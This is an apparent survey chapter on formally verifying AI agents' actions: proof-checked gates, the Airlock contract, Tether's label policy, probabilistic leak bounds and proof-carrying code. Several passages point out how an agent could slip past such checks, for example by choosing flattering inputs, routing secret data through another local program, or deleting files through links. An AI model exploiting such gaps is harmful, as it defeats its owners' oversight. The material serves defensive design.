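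Sometimes the owner can replace the vague word with a list. A file might count as sensitive if it is in one of four folders or somebody in the legal department has marked it. Such a list is exact and easy to check, but it can miss a salary table that somebody saved in the wrong folder.

It is also possible to define the word by analysing what it means. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, did this for "prevents", as part of a proposal for AI that locks a gun before a murder. On their definition, x prevents y from reaching a goal by an action if four conditions hold:

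- x knows that y wants the goal and intends to reach it.
- x knows that y intends to do something that will reach it unless x intervenes.
- x knows that the action will block the goal.
- x performs the action.

With this and a few other formulas, their prover took less than a second to show in a simulation that the gun must lock. In a second simulation, where the police needed to shoot the attacker, it took three seconds to show that the gun must not lock. The reasoning was fast because the simulation supplied the facts. A real system would have to determine what a stranger in a car park intends, and the definition doesn't help with that.

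The remaining option is to leave the judgment outside the logic. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use formal ethical principles to derive a "test proposition" that has to be true for each planned action. Observation, which may include machine learning, then determines whether it is true. The agreed hotel rating in Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract works similarly.

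For this to work, the people involved have to settle who or what will judge, which version of the procedure to use, what question it answers and where its input comes from. They also have to record each verdict. The proof can then use a statement such as "the agreed procedure returned 7 for this hotel", and a checker can compare that statement with the record. If the agent chooses the input, it can pick the most flattering description of a bad hotel, and the proof will still be valid.

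### When the detector can be wrong

Systems usually identify sensitive data with a classifier, which gives a probability and is sometimes wrong. The simplest approach is to turn each probability into a yes or no, for example by treating a message as sensitive if its probability is at least 50%. This loses information. Suppose an agent's output depends on two messages with probabilities of 45% and 25%. Neither reaches the cut-off, but the probability that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 70%.

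In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) keep the probabilities and calculate an upper bound on the chance that the whole sequence of actions breaks the rule. In their example, an agent uses a tool to remove confidential material from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends everything to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the tool fails with probability 0.1. The agent leaks confidential material if A is sensitive and the tool fails, or if B is sensitive.

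Nobody knows whether the three events are independent. If they were, the first route would have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total would be 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272. But the tool might fail only on the kind of material that A contains, in which case the first route has probability 0.1. The two routes might also never occur together, in which case their probabilities add up. The worst case is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A gate that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one if it used the worst case, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

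The difference is small here but can be very large. If an agent runs the same removal tool twice on one file, a calculation that assumes independence squares the failure probability, from 10% to 1%. But a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk may still be 10%.

Computing the exact worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a faster calculation that may overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it. They tested it on command-line tasks small enough to compute the exact answer too. With a 20% risk limit, their method blocked every sequence that exceeded the limit and no others, taking about a fifth of a second on average. A simulation that assumed independence caught 60% of the sequences that should have been blocked, and the best yes-or-no cut-off caught 72%. The researchers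 generated the detectors' probabilities at random, so these results show that the calculation is accurate but not how well real detectors perform.

The bound is only as reliable as the failure rates used to compute it. Engineers estimate these by testing each tool on examples with known answers, and 300 tests without a failure would support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues have to assume that attackers can't cause the failures, for example by phrasing secrets in a way the detector always misses. The bound also tends to rise towards 100% over long sequences that combine many files, even if each risk is tiny, so a gate using it would end up blocking almost everything.

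### Translating rules from ordinary language

Owners have already written their rules in handbooks, contracts and instructions to the agent, and a language model can translate these into formal rules far faster than a person can. The hard part is checking whether the translation is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that the text and the formal policy must allow the same actions in every state the system can reach.

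Nobody can check this criterion directly, because somebody has to interpret the text before it can be compared with the policy. For example, the policy definitely allows or forbids sending the payroll to the company's external accountant, but the text "don't share sensitive data with outsiders" leaves this unclear. If a language model interprets the text, it may be wrong, and it may give a different answer next time. The comparison is therefore only probably correct, even when the gate that enforces the policy is completely reliable.

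Partial checks are still useful. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) divides the task into coverage (every relevant requirement in the text has a formal counterpart) and faithfulness (every formal rule is justified by a requirement in the text). For coverage, the system splits the text into numbered requirements. For faithfulness, a language model translates each formal rule back into English without seeing the original text, and the system compares the translation with the original. A model that had seen the original might repeat what the rule was supposed to mean rather than what it actually means.

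The hospital example contains an error that this comparison can catch. Bringsjord and colleagues' formula for code J* gives robot R2 the duty to delay the drug, while their English version gives that duty to R1. A proof checker would not detect the error because it checks only the formula.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also compares the policy's decisions on recorded conversations with those of a language model given the original text. This can reveal disagreements worth investigating, but agreement is weaker evidence because this model and the one that translated the text may misread it in the same way. The system in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) combines back-translation with five simple checks that use no language model, and sends any suspicious rule to a person along with its source sentence.

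Recent measurements of translation accuracy vary widely with the task. Some of the lowest are for TLA+, a language for describing how a whole system may change over time. In *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), the strongest model tested wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, or 26% when it was given the names to use in the interface. Open models reached at most 1%. All the models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, so parsing is little evidence that a specification has the right meaning. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of attempts passed an automatic check of the specification's behaviour. The other three methods scored zero, partly because of simple faults such as missing modules.

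Models do much better on narrower tasks. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on turning help-desk requests into structured access policies, and their accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9%. Several models were nearly perfect on simple requests, but only the most capable were reliable on abstract ones.

The choice of formal language also matters. *NILE* (2026) had a language model translate English descriptions of sets of strings, such as all words that contain a certain pattern. The model was right 92% of the time when translating into a notation designed to stay close to the English wording, and 80% of the time when translating into the standard notations of computer science, where even simple ideas such as counting can require roundabout constructions. *LTLGuard* (2026) helped small models write formulas about what must always or eventually happen by restricting them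 to valid syntax and showing them relevant examples. The gains were largest for the models with the least prior knowledge of the notation. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls Lean too verbose for writing agents' rules, although LeanGuard's rules are written in it.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies define a correct answer differently. As *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* points out, a test that requires an exact match with one expert's version will mark down a translation that expresses the same rule in other words. Several of the studies also used small or older models, so the figures may soon be out of date. Even a model that is accurate on single rules will probably make a mistake somewhere when an owner has many of them. If errors were independent, a model that translated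 96.9% of rules correctly would get all 40 rules in a handbook right only 28% of the time. A person still has to read the formal rules before the gate enforces them, which is much easier if the rules are short and close to the original wording.

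## Choosing what to prove: the agent's program, its policy, its plan or each action

Once the owner has settled on exact rules, they must decide what the proof should be about. Suppose the rule is that refunds must not exceed what the customer paid. A proof about the agent's program would show that its code never decides to refund too much. A proof about its policy, the rules by which a gate permits or refuses actions, would show that no series of permitted refunds and vouchers can add up to more than the payment. A proof about a plan would cover one list of steps, such as refunding 50 today and 30 when the goods come back. A proof about an action would cover a single refund just before it goes out. The choice determines who has to find the proof, how much time they have, and how much of the work they must repeat when something changes.

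### The program

Model checking can prove properties of an agent's program. A computer explores every execution that a model allows and reports any that breaks a stated property. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies this method to systems such as satellites and cars with adaptive cruise control. Their software has a control system for continuous tasks, such as holding a steady speed, and a separate "rational agent" that makes the decisions.

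The agent is a program built from beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is an entry in the program's database, such as "the altitude is 1,000 feet". A plan sets out what to do when a certain event occurs and the database contains certain beliefs. Every decision therefore has an explicit reason in the code, so we can examine the decisions one by one.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe. This is weaker than proving that nothing bad ever happens, which would require a model of the surroundings good enough to predict the effects of every decision. For the weaker property, they only need to know what kinds of information can reach the agent, and the model checker then tries every combination. The guarantee holds no matter how the world behaves, but it covers only the agent's decisions, not their effects. A spending agent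 with the wrong balance in its database could pass such a check and still overspend. Dennis and colleagues nevertheless regard this property as the most important one to verify, particularly when people want to know whether the software would decide as a human operator would with the same sensor readings.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, used this approach on an unmanned aircraft in a flight simulator. Its decision-making agent, the Executive, took the aircraft from the airport ramp to its destination, repeatedly asking seven subsystems for news, including the fuel sensors and the link to air traffic control. The researchers formulated 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air, the official rules for pilots, and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, which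 covers what a competent pilot does without a written rule. Here are three of them in words:

- Whenever the Executive believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance to taxi.
- Whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder aircraft, it will eventually believe it has switched to its emergency avoidance phase.
- The Executive never permanently stops asking for the fuel level.

The property about intruders represents a rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right, but it does not mention turning. The Executive can only switch phase, so the researchers use the same formula for two other rules, including a commander's general duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. After the switch, a route planner works out the turn and the flight control system carries it out. The researchers assume that both work properly and that the sensors are accurate.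 The formula sets no deadline, so an Executive that switched too late to avoid the other aircraft would satisfy it.

Webster and colleagues built a second model that included positions, speeds and headings, so that they could check the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others. They considered only one kind of encounter, in which an intruder flies straight towards the aircraft at a constant altitude, and reduced the Executive to the plans it needed for avoiding a collision. The model checker varied the range of the aircraft's sensor from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the rule held in all of these roughly 1,000 cases. This result concerns the physical distance between two aircraft, but only in that kind of encounter. An intruder that approached from the side or changed altitude would require another model.

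Model checking a program can also prove that the agent fulfils its duties to act, which a gate cannot enforce. Webster and colleagues could show that the Executive keeps checking its fuel, and that it eventually diverts after learning that the airspace ahead has closed. These results hold only if the program continues to run.

Before the aircraft flies, the developers write the properties and the model checker does the search. Some model checkers run the actual program instead of a separate description of it. This removes one source of error, but it can take minutes, hours or even days, while ordinary model checking takes seconds.

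If the code changes, the check has to run again. Webster and colleagues found that one requirement was false for a version of the Executive, traced the mistake, corrected it and repeated the check. Less work is needed if only the assumptions about the surroundings change. Dennis and colleagues keep those assumptions out of the model and combine them with the model-checking results afterwards, so they can redo the final deduction without repeating the model checking.

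A language model computes its decisions using billions of numerical weights and has no list of plans to check. Proofs about neural networks exist, but in 2025 and 2026 they mostly cover small networks or small regions of input. A typical proof shows that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph, or that a small control network's output stays within bounds for a certain range of sensor readings. Such proofs don't cover inputs outside the region. For a language model that runs an agent, even stating what to prove is hard, because nobody has an exact definition of, for example, every message that might come from a fraudster.

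Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, therefore verifies the ordinary calculations around a language model but not the model itself. One proof concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent a text's meaning. It establishes a limit on how far the embedding can move when one rewording from a finite list replaces another. This limit is useful only if edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than rewordings that preserve it. In Koomullil's tests, this held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries designed to be difficult. Even then, the proof sets no limit for rewordings that are not on the list.

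### The policy

The gate's policy is usually far smaller than the agent, and it consists of explicit rules no matter what chooses the actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves facts about a policy for coding agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the computer's files and translates what the command did into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading a file, copying one or uploading one to the internet. The policy, written in Lean, then determines whether the changes may take effect.

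Under the policy, every file has a confidentiality label (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, from lowest to highest) and another label for whether its contents come from a trusted source. The agent also has labels, and its confidentiality label is the highest of anything it has read so far. When the agent copies a file, the copy gets the original's label.

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies the company's sensitive inventory into it, then tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits the first and refuses the second because the report's label has changed. It would also refuse if the agent had first passed the inventory through five temporary files. A policy that looks for particular past events needs a separate pattern for each length of copying chain, so it can miss a chain longer than its patterns cover.

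The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules, plus lists of exempt folders and approved internet addresses, so a gap is easy to miss. The researchers therefore stated seven invariants, conditions that should hold after every permitted action. Among other things, these require that secret data never enters the agent's context (the text that the language model works from) or leaves the local machines, and that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator privileges. Lean proofs establish that all seven hold from every starting state and after any number of permitted actions.

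No test could try all those sequences, but a proof by induction covers them by considering one action at a time. A simplified version of the argument about secret data goes like this:

1. At the start, the agent's confidentiality label is at most Sensitive. (Assumption.)
2. Suppose the label is still at most Sensitive just before some permitted action.
3. If the action is reading a file or receiving data from the network, the policy permits it only if the data's label is at most Sensitive. The agent's new label is the higher of its old label and the data's label, so it is at most Sensitive.
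4. The other nine kinds of action leave the agent's label unchanged.
5. The label is therefore at most Sensitive after the action, and by the same reasoning after every later one.

The full invariant also requires that data which started out secret can't reach the agent under a lower label, so the proof must also cover how each kind of action affects file labels.

Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs. If an invariant is false, the model can instead look for a counterexample, which is a sequence of permitted actions that ends in a bad state. Lean checks both proofs and counterexamples, so nobody has to trust the language model. This happens before the agent starts work, so the search can take as long as the developers will wait.

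Changing the rules means proving the invariants again. The researchers did this at every round of revision while a language model was helping them draft the policy. Changing the files' starting labels or replacing the agent requires no new proof, because the theorems cover every starting state and do not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The researchers also proved some facts that hold for any policy written in the policy language. For example, adding a permissive rule can never override another rule's refusal, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

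A policy that refused everything would satisfy all seven theorems without being useful, so Sistla and colleagues also tried each draft on recordings of harmless work. In their tests on recorded agent runs, Tether stopped every attack whose actions it could model and blocked a small share of the harmless runs.

The theorems also depend on the model of what each action does, and this model has gaps. The policy lets the agent send a secret file to another program on the same machine, but the model does not raise that program's label when it receives the file. If the program later sent the contents back, the agent could hold secret data while its own label stayed at Sensitive or below. The theorem would still be correct, because in the model the agent has received nothing secret.

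### The plan

A proof about a policy has to cover anything the agent might try. If the agent commits to a list of steps in advance, the proof only has to cover those steps. A proof-carrying plan comes with a proof that each step will be allowed when the agent reaches it and that the last step achieves the goal.

The usual method gives each step a precondition, which must be true before the step, and a postcondition, which will be true after it. The proof shows that the starting state satisfies the first precondition, that each postcondition guarantees the next precondition, and that the final postcondition guarantees the goal. Koomullil's framework includes certificates that chain the conditions for single actions in this way.

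Trying to prove a whole plan can reveal dead ends that checking each action would miss. Suppose an agent has 100 units to buy train tickets out and back. A gate that checks one purchase at a time would permit a ticket out for 60, but if the ticket back costs 50, the traveller is then stuck. An attempt to prove that the whole plan stays within the limit would fail before the agent spent anything, because 60 + 50 is more than 100.

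A proof about a plan relies on the steps turning out as expected. If the return train is full, the rest of the proof no longer applies, and the agent needs a new plan and a new proof. A plan can include alternatives, but ten steps with three possible outcomes each produce 3^10 = 59,049 possible courses of events. Agents built on language models usually choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so a proof about a fixed plan may soon stop being relevant.

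### Each action

Ciliberto and colleagues let the agent change its strategy at any time and require a proof for one tool call at a time. Their gate, the Airlock, determines what the agent has to prove, based on the contract, a model of what the tool can do, and the information the agent can see. The agent can find the proof with Lean's automatic methods, with its own language model, or by asking a separate prover, and the Airlock only checks it.

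The agent must prove the following obligation. For every state s that complies with the contract and is consistent with what the agent sees:

- the model allows at least one outcome of the call from s, and
- every outcome that the model allows from s complies with the contract.

In symbols, let v be what the agent sees, C(s) mean that s complies, and D(s, s′) mean that the model allows the call to lead from s to s′. The obligation is then

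∀s [ (View(s) = v and C(s)) → ( ∃s′ D(s, s′) and ∀s′ (D(s, s′) → C(s′)) ) ]

where s ranges over states in which the contract is in force.

The proof has to cover every such s because the agent may not know which state it is in. If it can see only that between 1,500 and 1,700 euros have been committed, the proof must work for 1,700. "Outcome" here includes every state that might occur during the call, so an action that breaks the contract for a moment and then repairs the damage fails. It also includes changes that the call doesn't cause, such as new mail arriving.

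The first half of the obligation requires at least one outcome to exist, because a statement about every outcome is automatically true when there are none. Suppose the model of a booking tool describes only positive amounts, and the agent requests a booking for −500 euros. The model allows no outcomes for this call, so the statement that every outcome complies is true. Without the first half, the agent could prove this in one line, and the Airlock would run a call whose effects nobody has described. The requirement doesn't guarantee that the call will succeed or even finish, since the model may include failures and endless waiting among the outcomes.

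Ciliberto and colleagues use the same feature to attach conditions to tools. In their travel contract, a family's money is held in the Airlock until the travel agency's agent has arranged the trip. The model of the tool that releases the money allows an outcome only if all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. The agent must therefore prove that the work is complete before the agency can be paid, and the family cannot withhold the money once the agent has proved this.

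### The travel contract step by step

The contract requires every hotel to have the agreed rating of at least 7. It also limits the trip's total commitments to 2,000 euros, including fees, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate.

In the example session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the obligation is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again to try to get a higher rating, but gets the same 5 from the record. It then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books the first night for 900 euros.

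Suppose the agent next wants to book a second night for 700 euros at another hotel with a high enough rating. According to the tool's model, the booking either leaves the committed total as it is or raises it by 700. The budget part of the proof is short:

1. The total during and after the call is either 900 or 1,600. (From the model.)
2. Both are at most 2,000. (Arithmetic.)

The booking goes through because the model allows an outcome, the hotel has the required rating, and the call does not send the passport anywhere.

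For the third night, the agent tries to book a room at 450 euros. The total will be 2,050 if the booking succeeds and 1,600 if it fails. Every outcome has to comply with the contract, and 2,050 doesn't, so the obligation is false. No proof of it exists, and a sound checker will reject whatever the agent submits. A room at 380 euros passes, since the highest possible total is 1,980.

These totals count what the hotels are allowed to charge, which may be more than they do charge. The Airlock records each limit before it asks the payment provider to authorize the payment, and it never lowers the limit afterwards, because further charges might arrive late. If the first hotel charged only 850 euros, the 450-euro room would have brought actual spending to exactly 2,000 euros, but the Airlock would still have refused it.

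A simpler gate might cap each night at 600 euros, so that three nights cost at most 1,800. This cap would have ruled out the bookings at 900 and 700, even though the whole trip fits the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule that uses the same models and the same view of the state can admit a call for which their obligation is false.

For the travel budget alone, a gate that kept a running total would allow and block the same calls as the Airlock. But if no program can decide every obligation, a gate that always decides on its own must block some safe calls. The Airlock can allow any of those calls for which the agent finds a proof.

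### Allowing for time spent proving

The state may change while the agent looks for a proof and the Airlock checks it. During this time, the Airlock regularly runs its own control step, in which it rereads the state and then waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. Unlike an ordinary gate, the Airlock can therefore act without the agent. In the travel contract, for example, it returns the family's money if the visa is refused or 30 days have passed.

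To intervene in time, the Airlock needs a reserve. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the current jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. Stopping them can add as much as 10 euros to the bill, so the contract must keep the bill at or below 990 euros while the jobs are running. If the control step runs once a minute, it can safely wait another minute only while the bill is at most 988 euros. Above that, it has to stop the jobs.

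Now suppose the bill stands at 900 and the agent wants to make an immediate purchase for 70 euros. If the purchase went ahead at once, the bill would be 970, comfortably within the limit. But the proof takes time, and the jobs keep adding to the bill. The agent therefore has to prove what Ciliberto and colleagues call a delayed obligation, which allows for up to n control steps between the moment the agent saw the state and the moment the call runs. The original obligation must hold in every state that those steps could lead to. In this example, the agent must prove

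900 + 2n + 70 ≤ 990

which is true for n up to 10. If the Airlock accepts the proof after eight control steps, the purchase can go ahead. If it takes eleven, the request has expired and the agent must start again from a newer view of the state. A larger n gives the agent more time but makes the statement harder to prove, and here anything above 10 makes it false.

The allowance covers only the Airlock's own steps, so the proof no longer counts if the agent has made another call in the meantime. In the travel contract, only the Airlock's tools can add a commitment, so waiting doesn't affect the budget and the same arithmetic works for any n.

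Under these arrangements, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment from its start until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The theorem holds if the checker is sound, the models include everything that can happen, and the Airlock works as described. It doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or intelligence, so the agency can replace its language model without proving anything again.

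The agent needs a proof for every call, because an accepted proof authorizes only one call. Many of these proofs can reuse general facts about a tool, such as the most a payment can cost. If the tool changes, somebody has to revise its model and any facts that depend on that model. The researchers have not yet measured how often working agents can find the proofs they need, or how much useful work the agents would complete.

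### Evaluating preconditions instead

Koomullil's framework also checks single actions, but it does not require the agent to search for a proof. People write preconditions for each type of action, and a program checked by Lean evaluates them before the action runs. The check is fast, but it is effective only if people have thought of the right preconditions.

In a trial on a controlled file system, this method blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, well short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. A deny-list, which blocks commands that match forbidden patterns, blocked 28%. The method also blocked none of the legitimate actions that deleted or overwrote something, which matters because people are likely to switch off a gate that interrupts ordinary work.

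The checking had worked, but some preconditions were incomplete, and the log of the actions that got through showed which ones needed extending. For instance, a precondition for deleting a file might require only that the file's name start with the project's folder, which would still allow the agent to delete a file elsewhere through a link in that folder.

Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts don't need such a list of preconditions, but someone still has to describe what each tool can do. If the model of the delete tool leaves out links, the agent can prove that the deletion is safe and still delete the same file.

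### What speaks for each choice

| Subject of the proof | What it shows | Who finds it, and when | What to redo after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The code makes the required decisions for every modelled input | A model checker, before deployment | The check, if the code changes; only the final deduction, if separate assumptions about the surroundings change |
| Policy | No sequence of permitted actions breaks an invariant | A language model or other prover, before deployment | The proofs, if a rule or the model of an action changes; nothing, if the agent changes |
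| Plan | Every step is allowed and the last one achieves the goal | The planner, before the first step | The remaining steps and their proof, if a step turns out unexpectedly |
| Action | Every modelled outcome of one call keeps the contract | The agent or its prover, just before the call | A new proof for every call; nothing else, if the agent changes |

A proof about the program is a good choice when the decision-making code is short and explicit, and when the rule requires the agent to do some things as well as avoid others. The aircraft's Executive meets both conditions. An agent that leaves its decisions to a language model does not meet the first, though the method can still be useful for the ordinary code around the model.

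For an agent that takes thousands of routine actions a day under rules that seldom change, a proof about the policy is usually the best choice, because the difficult proof search happens once and the gate only has to evaluate the rules at run time. However, a fixed policy will probably refuse some actions that would have been safe.

It is worth proving that a plan obeys the rules when a half-finished job would do a lot of damage and the environment is predictable, as when an agent moves a company's records from one database to another. Proving each action separately suits agents that need to improvise, particularly if they work for somebody else and the possible loss is large enough to justify waiting for each proof.

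An owner can also combine these methods. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a proof about a policy can supply proofs about actions. If a theorem shows that every call a rule admits is safe, the agent can prove a call safe by checking that the rule admits it and citing the theorem. It has to search for a new proof only when the rule doesn't admit the call. But allowing such an exception can break an assumption the theorem relies on. The cap of 600 euros a night keeps a three-night trip within 2,000 euros only if every night is within the cap. After one night at 900 euros, two more at 600 would bring the total to 2,100, so the agent then has to prove that each further booking fits the remaining budget.

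## Checking a supplied proof

Whatever the owner decides to prove, the checker receives the proof as a file. It first parses the text into a list of steps, rejecting the file if the text is malformed. Each step must name a rule of inference and the earlier steps that the rule uses. The checker looks up the rule, applies it to those earlier steps, and compares the result with the step's stated conclusion. It rejects any step that cites itself or a later step, because a circular argument could prove anything.

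Some inference rules have extra conditions. For instance, the spending proof could cover every fee f up to 5 only because it assumed nothing else about f. Someone who assumes that f = 4 can correctly derive 90 + f ≤ 100, but the checker must not let them conclude from this that "for every fee f up to 5, 90 + f ≤ 100". Once every step has passed, the checker compares the last line with the obligation, which the gate must have written itself.

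Many checkers, including Lean's, do all this by checking types. In ordinary programming, types such as "number" and "text" limit what a function can accept. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Applying a rule to the wrong steps is therefore a type error, like dividing text by a number.

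### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, operating systems began to let users add small programs to the system's core, where a mistake can damage everything else on the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies such a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. The host system publishes its safety policy in advance and checks the proof before running the program.

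In one example, an operating system keeps a table with two words of memory for each user, a tag and a data word. The user's program may read both, but may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. When the program starts, it receives the tag's address, a. The data word is at a + 8. The operating system guarantees that both addresses are readable, and that a + 8 is writable if the tag is not 0.

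The example program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word when the tag allows it. To find out what needs proving, the host works backwards from the last instruction to the first. An instruction that reads memory adds the requirement that its address be readable, one that writes adds the requirement that its address be writable, and a conditional jump splits the requirements into two cases. The result is an obligation with three parts, which must hold for every address and every state of memory that fit the host's guarantee:

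- a + 8 is readable.
- a + 8 − 8 is readable.
- If the word at a + 8 − 8 is not 0, then a + 8 is writable.

The expression a + 8 − 8 appears because the program computes the data word's address first and then subtracts 8 to get back to the tag. The proof has to show that this expression equals a. The machine's arithmetic starts again from 0 after 2^64 − 1, so the policy's rule for cancelling the 8s applies only if a is a valid 64-bit value. The host guarantees that too, and the rest of the proof follows directly from the host's guarantee. Necula and Lee's checker validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

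Because the host derives the obligation from the code it received, it doesn't need a signature to show who wrote the code. If somebody alters the program to write to the data word without checking the tag, the host will require a proof that a + 8 is writable whatever the tag is, and the old proof does not establish this. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes any tampering as either detected or harmless, because a changed program that still passes the check is still safe. The supplier has to state and prove an invariant for each loop.

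### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that check each message arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy allowed a filter to read only the message and a small scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, which guaranteed that every filter would finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the machine's low-level language.

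| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size including proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were typically about three times as large as the code. When the prover ran without help, finding each proof took 5 to 10 seconds, at least 2,000 times as long as checking it. Sometimes the prover could not finish a proof until a programmer added a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0.

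After the check, the filters ran without further safety tests. They were about ten times as fast as filters for the standard system of the time, which interpreted each filter and tested its memory accesses as it ran. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on the measured network.

These were short programs without loops, and the policy covered little more than memory access. Necula doubted that proving programs safe one by one in this way would scale to realistic sizes, and suggested that compilers produce the proofs as they translate the code. The division of labour between supplying a proof and checking it has lasted better than the particular method, and the Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues designed for agents uses it too.

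### Why a small kernel is enough

Suppose every rule in the kernel derives only true statements from true statements. If the assumptions are true, the first line of an accepted proof is also true, because it depends only on them. The second line follows from the assumptions and perhaps the first line, so it is true as well, and so on down to the obligation. This holds whether the lines came from a solver, a language model or a random-number generator. Bugs in the prover may waste a lot of time, but they can't make a correct kernel accept a false statement when the assumptions are true.

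Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, describes two ways to build a system on this principle. In one, only a few trusted functions can create theorems, so any other program has to call them to create one. In the other, which Lean uses, the untrusted programs write out a complete proof and the kernel then checks it. Because the proof is written out, people can store it, send it elsewhere and check it again with different software.

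The kernel still has to be right. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, and they expected that any programmer who distrusted it could write another. Lean's logic is much richer, which makes it easier to state and prove things but leaves more room for errors in the kernel. Carneiro wrote a second checker for Lean in Lean itself and proved parts of it correct (*Lean4Lean*, 2026). The work uncovered one bug that affected soundness, which developers have since fixed. *Lean4Lean* reports that the new checker runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

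### When checking is expensive

Checking a proof can be hard, because the checker has to read the whole proof and some proofs are enormous. The packet filters did fit the common view that proofs are hard to find but easy to check.

One of the largest proofs concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². The problem asks whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825. To confirm the first half, a checker only has to test each triple in one colouring. A proof of the second half has to rule out all 2^7825 colourings, and theirs took up about 200 terabytes. A machine reading a gigabyte every second would need more than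 two days just to read it. The researchers also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, but anyone who wants to check it has to rebuild the full proof first.

The same imbalance can arise at a gate. One counterexample is enough to refute an obligation, but if the only way to prove it for every situation is to list cases, the proof may be too long to use.

A better form of proof can sometimes avoid the list. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) describes a checker for proofs that no sequence of actions reaches a certain goal. In the puzzle Rush Hour, for example, the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out, but from some starting positions another car will always block the exit. The simplest type of proof describes a set of positions, and the checker confirms that the set contains the starting position, that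 no move leads out of the set, and that the red car hasn't escaped in any of its positions. If we treat a broken rule as the "goal", the same kind of proof shows that an agent can never break it. A short formula can describe a huge number of positions, but the checker must be able to work with that formula efficiently. Combining two sets, for example, is easy in some notations but can be very slow in others.

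A short proof can also take a long time to check. Lean's kernel accepts that two expressions are equal if it can calculate that they have the same value. An agent could therefore write a program that examines a billion possible timetables and submit a one-line proof that amounts to "this program returns true, by calculation". The kernel would have to run the program to check that line.

A proof's size can be a poor guide to how long it takes to check. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares checkers for Lean, reported that the official checker needed 66.9 seconds of processor time for a 331.7-megabyte test and 14 seconds for one about 3,000 times smaller, at 110.6 kilobytes. The checker's design also matters. The fastest one in the comparison checked the smaller file in just over a millisecond. On the whole of Mathlib, which is 5.9 gigabytes, the official checker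 took 33.7 minutes and the fastest took 63 seconds.

Even the choice of logic can affect how long checking takes. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a framework whose checking method can take exponential time in the worst case. Necula later identified a simpler fragment of it that leaves out the feature responsible but is still expressive enough for proof-carrying code.

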